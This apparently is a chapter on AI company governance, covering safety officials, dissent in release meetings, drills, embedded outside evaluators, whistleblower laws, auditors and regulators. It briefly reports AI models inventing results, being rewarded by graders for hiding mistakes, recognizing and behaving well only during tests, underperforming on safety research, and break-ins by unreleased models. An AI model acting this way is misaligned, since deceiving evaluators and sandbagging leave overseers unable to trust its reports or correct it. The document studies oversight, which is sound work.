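When control moves upward under threat, it usually moves toward people who are also responsible for the schedule. A company can counter this by requiring someone else, a safety official, to approve each model before release. The official has a separate budget and gets results directly from the testers. The board, not the chief executive, appoints and dismisses the official. An executive who disagrees with the official must appeal to the board in writing. The appeal matters because the official may be wrong, and this arrangement also concentrates power.

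The bodies that AI companies have set up fall short of this in different ways.

| Body | Where it sits | Power over a release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms | Recommends | Leadership can reject its advice or decide without it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | On the board | Reviews decisions, which the board can reverse | A release doesn't have to wait for it |
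| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | On the staff | Decides together with the chief executive | The policy has no rule for a disagreement |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Above or outside management | Must approve if the case rests largely on the risk from rivals | Otherwise they normally learn of a decision afterwards |

Anthropic's officer formally has more say than OpenAI's advisers, but how much more depends on what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree. The OpenAI teams that respond to serious alerts, though lower in the hierarchy, may come closer than anyone else at either company to having real authority to stop something. But their authority covers work in progress, not the decision to release a model.

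Internal countermeasures have had encouraging results on submarines and mixed results at NASA, where the agency's head could still overrule both the chief engineer and the head of safety.

An official with stop authority can also fail because they haven't seen the evidence, like the quality auditors at Davis-Besse. Product managers may stop volunteering bad news to an official who often says no, so testers should send their results to the official directly.

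### Real dissenters and assigned critics

A group may have all the facts it needs and still decide badly because each important fact is known to only one member. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. At a release meeting, a tester might know that the test was too easy, an engineer that training rewarded confident answers, and a support manager that customers have been complaining. Each fact looks minor until someone combines it with the others. Measures that bring out disagreement are meant to keep the group from considering only part of what its members know.

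Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, studied 135 groups of three people who had to choose the best of four job candidates. In 19 groups every member had all the information, and all 19 chose correctly. In the other groups, the researchers divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone, and varied which candidates members preferred before the group met.

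| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All three members favored the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and at least one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the available information, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent. In one unanimous group, the members stated their preferences and chose a candidate without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

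The difference between 7 and 26 percent was barely statistically significant, and the 1985 experiment that introduced this kind of problem found no benefit from disagreement. There is much stronger evidence that having a member who was right helped. The groups also faced no threat, so the experiment can't show whether people would still disagree openly with a release date at stake.

Many companies would find it easier to assign a critic, or devil's advocate, than to find a real one, and this seems better than nothing. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that middle managers made better decisions with a devil's advocate, or with a structured debate between opposing plans, than when they sought consensus. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate also made better decisions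 than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out.

Sincere dissenters help groups even more than assigned critics do. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the role, one whose opinion didn't, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of them. In an earlier experiment, people facing a devil's advocate mostly thought up further support for their original view, which may explain the difference. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) similarly reports that, among 201 employees and managers, real disagreement did more than an assigned critic to stop groups from looking mainly for information that favored their first choice.

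A company should look first for people who already disagree. One easy way to find them is to have everyone write down a recommendation and the reasons for it before the meeting, when nobody knows what the chief executive thinks. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that groups with a directive leader searched for information in a more one-sided way, which is a reason for the chief executive to speak last.

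A company can require a minority report, in which anyone who opposes a recommendation writes down why, and the objection must accompany the recommendation to whoever makes the decision. Before the Challenger launch, such a rule would have sent the Thiokol engineers' objections to the shuttle program's manager. The rule works only if someone who disagrees is willing to sign a report. A company could require one for every release to reduce the stigma of writing it, but when everyone agrees, the report would have to come from an assigned critic who doesn't oppose the release.

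Anonymous channels protect employees who won't sign a complaint, but in a team of four, colleagues can often guess who wrote it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attributed the benefit of dissent mainly to more intense discussion, and an anonymous writer can't join in to answer questions. Such channels are therefore better suited to reporting that a manager hid a result than to arguing about what the result means. A channel that the company runs is also only as trustworthy as the company, a weakness that legally required channels are meant to address.

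### Training juniors to speak up

Airlines and armed forces have tried to solve the same problem with crew resource management, training that teaches crews to share information and junior members to challenge the captain. The US Navy requires every aviator to complete a ground course and an assessed flight, real or simulated, each year. In *Reexamining threat rigidity*, Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009) recommend this kind of training as a remedy for rigid responses in emergencies. They based the recommendation on a synthesis of other research and did not test it themselves.

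Crew resource management training changes what people do, at least for a while. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies of medical teams in acute care. It reports effects in standard deviations (*d*), which describe how widely individual scores vary.

| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person would outscore |
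|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.05 | About 85% |
| Attitudes | 0.22 | About 59% |
| Behavior | 1.25 | About 89% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The effect was large on behavior but small on attitudes, which suggests that people can learn to speak up without changing their minds much about teamwork. But there wasn't enough evidence to conclude that patients did better, or that the effects lasted.

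Evidence about accidents is just as inconclusive. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, analyzed 51,570 survey responses from US naval aviators, along with tests of knowledge and attitudes and the accident record from 1997 to 2007. The aviators thought the training was useful and generally knew the material, but the researchers found no good evidence that it had affected the accident rate. Two earlier studies of the Navy's training had contradicted each other. The Navy trains everyone, so the researchers had no untrained group for comparison, and accidents are rare enough that a real benefit could be hard to detect.

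Team training in general has a better record. McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance*, pooled controlled tests of 72 programs with 8,439 participants and found medium-sized improvements in teamwork and performance. An AI company could probably teach testers to object more clearly, but this research doesn't show whether that would prevent a bad release.

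Such courses can also put the burden on the wrong people, since a test evaluator who speaks clearly will still get nowhere with an executive who has stopped listening. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a study of hospital teams, criticizes earlier research for training juniors to be braver while neglecting how leaders keep them silent. In the study's simulated case, obstetricians secretly followed a script and made deliberate errors of judgment or conduct at five points, so that the researchers could see what led the others to speak up or stay silent.

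### Drills for a failed evaluation

Companies can run drills, since people fall back on what they have practiced. In a drill, a small group invents a failed evaluation and sends it through the normal system. The group records how long the result takes to reach the person who can stop the release, which people never receive it, and whether engineers can halt a training run when told to. The drill could also use the method from the obstetrics study, with a senior executive deliberately proposing to skip the second test so that the organizers can see whether anyone objects.

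The case for drills at AI companies is an argument by analogy. Research on team training supports practice in general, and the simulator study in which airline captains pretended to be incapacitated revealed a problem that no written procedure would have shown.

Drills fail if staff know they are being tested and behave unusually well, or if every drill repeats the last accident. OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face breach had the second weakness, and people can become as narrowly prepared as models. Some drills should therefore involve a fault that the usual repair won't fix, so that staff practice noticing when the procedure doesn't fit the problem.

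### Separate safety teams

Gilbert's solution to rigid routines at newspapers was a separate unit, funded by the parent company but not bound by its routines. An AI company could similarly give its safety team its own managers, budget and methods. The team would not be rushing to finish the release, so it could question the standard test while the product team was trying to pass it.

But attempts to replicate Gilbert's account have had mixed results, and a difference between newspaper web units and safety teams also weakens the comparison. A web unit could succeed by winning its own readers, but a safety team succeeds only if the parent company acts on its findings. That becomes harder the further the team is from the product group, because it hears about design choices later and engineers have less reason to trust its judgment. A separate team may also be easier to underfund or close, as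 when Davis-Besse disbanded its independent safety engineers.

A company can set up a safety team and publicly promise it resources without giving the team control over them. OpenAI's superalignment team worked on controlling future AI far more capable than people, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, he said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

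A separate team that can only advise tends to gain independence but lose influence. It loses less influence if a release can't go ahead without its test, and if some of its members spend part of each year working alongside the engineers who train the models. However, people find it harder to fail the work of colleagues they recently worked beside.

### The failed honesty test, with preparation

Suppose the hypothetical lab whose model failed an honesty test a month before release had adopted all these measures. The model invents results in 45 of 500 assignments, or 9 percent, which is above the limit of 2 percent.

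The release manager suspends the release date that afternoon, as the rule requires. The result goes to a fixed list of people, including the safety official and the board's safety committee, and nobody in the product group can remove anyone from it. The company added the head of customer support after a drill in the spring revealed that she wasn't on the list.

Before the first meeting, everyone writes a page. The tester points out that the broken tool always returns the same error message, which a model could learn to recognize. An engineer mentions that an automated grader used in training gave high marks to reports that sounded complete. The head of support has 30 complaints that the model already on sale invented results. The chief executive, who wants to retrain and release on time, speaks last.

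The product team tries the usual fix, more training on honest examples, while the separate safety team writes a new test in which tools fail in unfamiliar ways. Two weeks later, the model invents results in 7 of 500 assignments on the old test and 35 of 500 on the new one. With only the old test, the lab would have released the model on schedule with a passing score.

The safety official refuses to sign. The head of product writes a minority report that makes a serious case for release, arguing that rival models are no more honest and that a warning to customers would be enough. The chief executive appeals, and the board's committee reads the report and the official's reasons, then upholds the refusal. Engineers correct the grader and repeat part of the training, and the company releases the model seven weeks late.

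The chief executive could easily have asked the board to raise the limit to 10 percent instead. Under the lab's rules, a looser limit would apply only to the next model, but directors who cared enough about the launch could repeal that rule too. They would have to do so in writing, with the 7 percent score and the official's refusal in front of them.

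## Countermeasures from outside the company

In that example, everyone who could delay the release worked for the lab or sat on its board. If the directors had repealed the rule, nobody outside would have heard about the 7 percent. Outsiders can make it harder for a company to drop such a rule quietly. How much harder depends on what they can see, how much they rely on the company, and whether they can stop anything.

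### Evaluators inside the building

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. Evaluators have to work inside the company to examine those monitors and procedures.

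On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access." According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks.

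A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The terms vary widely between the agreements.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's risk assessors do | Its findings, which Anthropic says it cannot veto | Material in preset categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
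| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, safety-case documents | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
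| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, though OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

Apollo's limit on using what employees say is directly relevant to the narrowing of information. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team over lunch that a grader had been rewarding models for hiding their mistakes. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow Apollo to report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.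 A public refusal would be awkward for OpenAI, so the rule may be less restrictive than it looks.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the fullest terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to do the assessment. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because unreleased models carried out the summer's break-ins. But Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. This may be the most useful clause in any of the agreements, because executives won't be able to edit bad news before directors see it.

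In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks the program falls short of the pledge, but he welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to act and he considers the four evaluators credible. He has doubts about Goodfire, whose role looks to him like contract work.

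Even limited access can change what a company does: METR's test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring.

### Conclusions without the evidence

In its public Risk Report for August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the unpublished version, where it gave a central estimate just under two, which it suspected was too high, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

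The number matters because Anthropic has a threshold for the automation of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could hardly have made that argument.

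Readers still had to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Redactions in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, hid almost nothing important to the conclusions. AI R&D acceleration was a more commercially sensitive subject, and Anthropic said it removed details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

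That pattern fits a company protecting a trade secret, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from these reports, not just information in the preset categories it described in October. METR had started the work in August, and it is unclear whether the October terms applied to any of it.

Observers disagree about how far to trust METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of its models, and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with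 such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

The second point seems right, and METR's record partly answers the first. Its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report (METR, 2026) found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." Evaluators too friendly with Anthropic to criticize it would not have published that. METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both the May and November reviews. The harder test of its independence will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and Anthropic disagrees.

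Better terms can't fix two problems that Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Because examiners of AI models mostly have to use judgment, while bank examiners can apply accounting rules, hiding the evidence behind that judgment hurts readers more than it would in banking.

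### What the law protects when an employee speaks

An embedded evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show, so employees may come across information that the evaluator never sees. Whether employees can safely pass it on depends on where they work, what their job is and whom they tell.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting, or bar them by contract from reporting, a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company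 with power over them or power to investigate.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. They must give the person who complained monthly updates and share complaints with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors therefore still receive complaints if executives stop listening, as the theory predicts they will.

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors or a product engineer who finds a dangerous result while working on something else. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they report that an employer broke the law, and a company can build an alarming model legally.

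New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours but contains no whistleblower protection, so staff in New York have to rely on the state's labor law. That law is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report a practice to a supervisor or a public body, if they reasonably believe the practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to involve a minimum number of casualties.

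The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees, and it makes the employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. People can report inside the company or to an authority, and the EU's AI Office has an online channel that accepts anonymous reports. They may go public if an earlier report brought no proper response, or if they have good reason to fear imminent danger or retaliation. But the report has to concern a breach of law, so an alarming test result that the company handled legally may not qualify.

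None of these laws clearly protects someone who gives confidential information to a private safety group. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him for the way he communicated with METR, could have reported a sufficiently grave danger to California's attorney general under SB 53. The act does not list METR as a recipient, though METR's staff would probably have understood such a report better than the attorney general's staff.

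Legislators could add evaluators to that list. Companies would object, with some reason, that trade secrets would pass to groups with no duty to protect them. A narrower rule might cover only evaluators who already have a confidentiality agreement with the company. An employee could then give METR the full version of a finding it was already entitled to examine, without putting the company's secrets at greater risk.

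### Auditors whom the companies choose

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord gave no dates for its promises. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals at a meeting on 3 December.

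By 31 December, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also publish a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that companies face no penalty for missing a date.

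The deadlines are in an odd order, because the auditors are supposed to be in place a month before the minimum standards they will audit against. A bigger weakness is that each company hires its own auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, and normally chose and paid the auditor. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher.

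For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors then falsely reported far fewer factories as compliant, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and smoke is much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive. But vague standards should make it easier for an auditor to please a client. AI companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else pick the auditor. The accord's deadlines, as reported, do not require this.

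### Who could block a release

Evaluators and auditors can embarrass a company, but only a government can legally stop it. The US Commerce Department did so in June with an export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5. Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator within the department with a less ad hoc power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December, and none would override stricter state laws. Transformer compared the three proposals that week in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

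Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased, so the company would have the burden of proof, as a shipyard does under SUBSAFE. Transformer describes no such requirement in the other two proposals, so the regulator would presumably have to notice a danger and act against a company that wanted to release its model.

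Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could still block a model, but might have to argue each case without a fixed rule to cite. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be better placed than any outside inspector to know when a company had played down a result. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's models become more capable, and make developers liable for harm their models cause third parties without being instructed to. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a long time in this industry.

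Regulators don't always use their legal powers. The NRC had the authority to close the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in November 2001 and had drafted an order to do so, but it negotiated instead. An approval rule like Schiff's would have helped, because the plant could not have kept running while officials hesitated. Applied to AI, such a rule would also delay harmless models whenever the regulator was short of staff.

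Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, request access to a model to test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one.

| Measure | Access | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Nonprofit, but Anthropic can end the access | Can publish, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | Agreed scope, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | OpenAI chose them, and vets Transluce's staff | Can publish, subject to redactions. Transluce can go to the board's committee. |
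| Employees protected by law | Whatever their work shows them | Their employer pays them | Can alert an authority |
| Auditors under the accord | Not specified in the published deadlines | Each company hires its own | None specified |
| US regulator, as proposed | Evaluations, and staff inside companies under the SAFE AI Act | Government | Could block a model |
| European Commission | Can demand documents and test models | Government | Can fine, restrict or withdraw |

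The Commission has power over the labs, but none of its staff work inside them, so it would often need an evaluator or an employee to tell it where to look. Those people have the most access but the least power, which is a good reason to let embedded assessors take an unredacted finding to a regulator without asking the company first.

### When scrutiny is the threat

All these measures could backfire. Threat-rigidity theory predicts that managers who experience an inspector as a threat will restrict information. They might write vaguer reports, settle sensitive matters by phone, or skip a test because an outsider would read the result. Even managers who aren't panicking might do these things on a lawyer's advice.

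Meta's research rules after Frances Haugen's disclosures may be an example. Aviation has better data. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could be punished for mistakes they reported, and they filed 15 reports in the last year under the old rules. Denmark then passed a law that kept reports confidential and protected most people who promptly reported their own errors from punishment. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year. More mistakes surely can't explain a 65-fold increase. The same law made reporting compulsory, though, so removing the threat of punishment can't explain all of it either.

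American pilots have had a similar system since the 1970s. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines'. The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975 and handed it to NASA in 1976, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses.

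NASA removes the names from aviation safety reports and publishes the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. People have filed more than two million reports. Nobody can say how many crashes the reporting system has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

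An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could let a tester tell a neutral body that a result had been removed from a report, or that a model had nearly escaped its sandbox. SB 53 already requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but those reports come from the company and mostly concern serious harm rather than near misses. Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation, because perhaps four people at a lab know about a particular test, while the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots.

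There is also evidence against the objection. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a US Environmental Protection Agency program that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. In a 2008 paper, they found that factories were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Scrutiny apparently led factories to disclose more, at least where doing so brought a lighter penalty than getting caught. The study could not count undisclosed violations, so some factories may have disclosed more while also hiding more.

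Protecting people who report problems does not ensure that developers run safety tests, so the usual answer is to require testing. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to document the results. Medicine shows why the documentation matters. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what medical journals published. FDA reviewers had judged 36 of the trials negative or questionable. Journals presented only three of those that way, while 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Doctors got a badly distorted picture from the journals, but the FDA had the results of all 74 trials because companies had to submit them.

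Companies can also learn to pass a required test. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model may recognize a test and behave well during it even if nobody designed it to. GPT-6 Astra, for example, kept recognizing Apollo's tests. A regulator could instead require developers to investigate a danger, such as deception, and let outsiders choose the tests and change them often.

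A legislature can only require tests for dangers that someone has thought of. A law written in 2025 probably would not have required OpenAI to check whether its model worked less hard on safety research. OpenAI learned that it did because employees noticed something odd and the company let them investigate.
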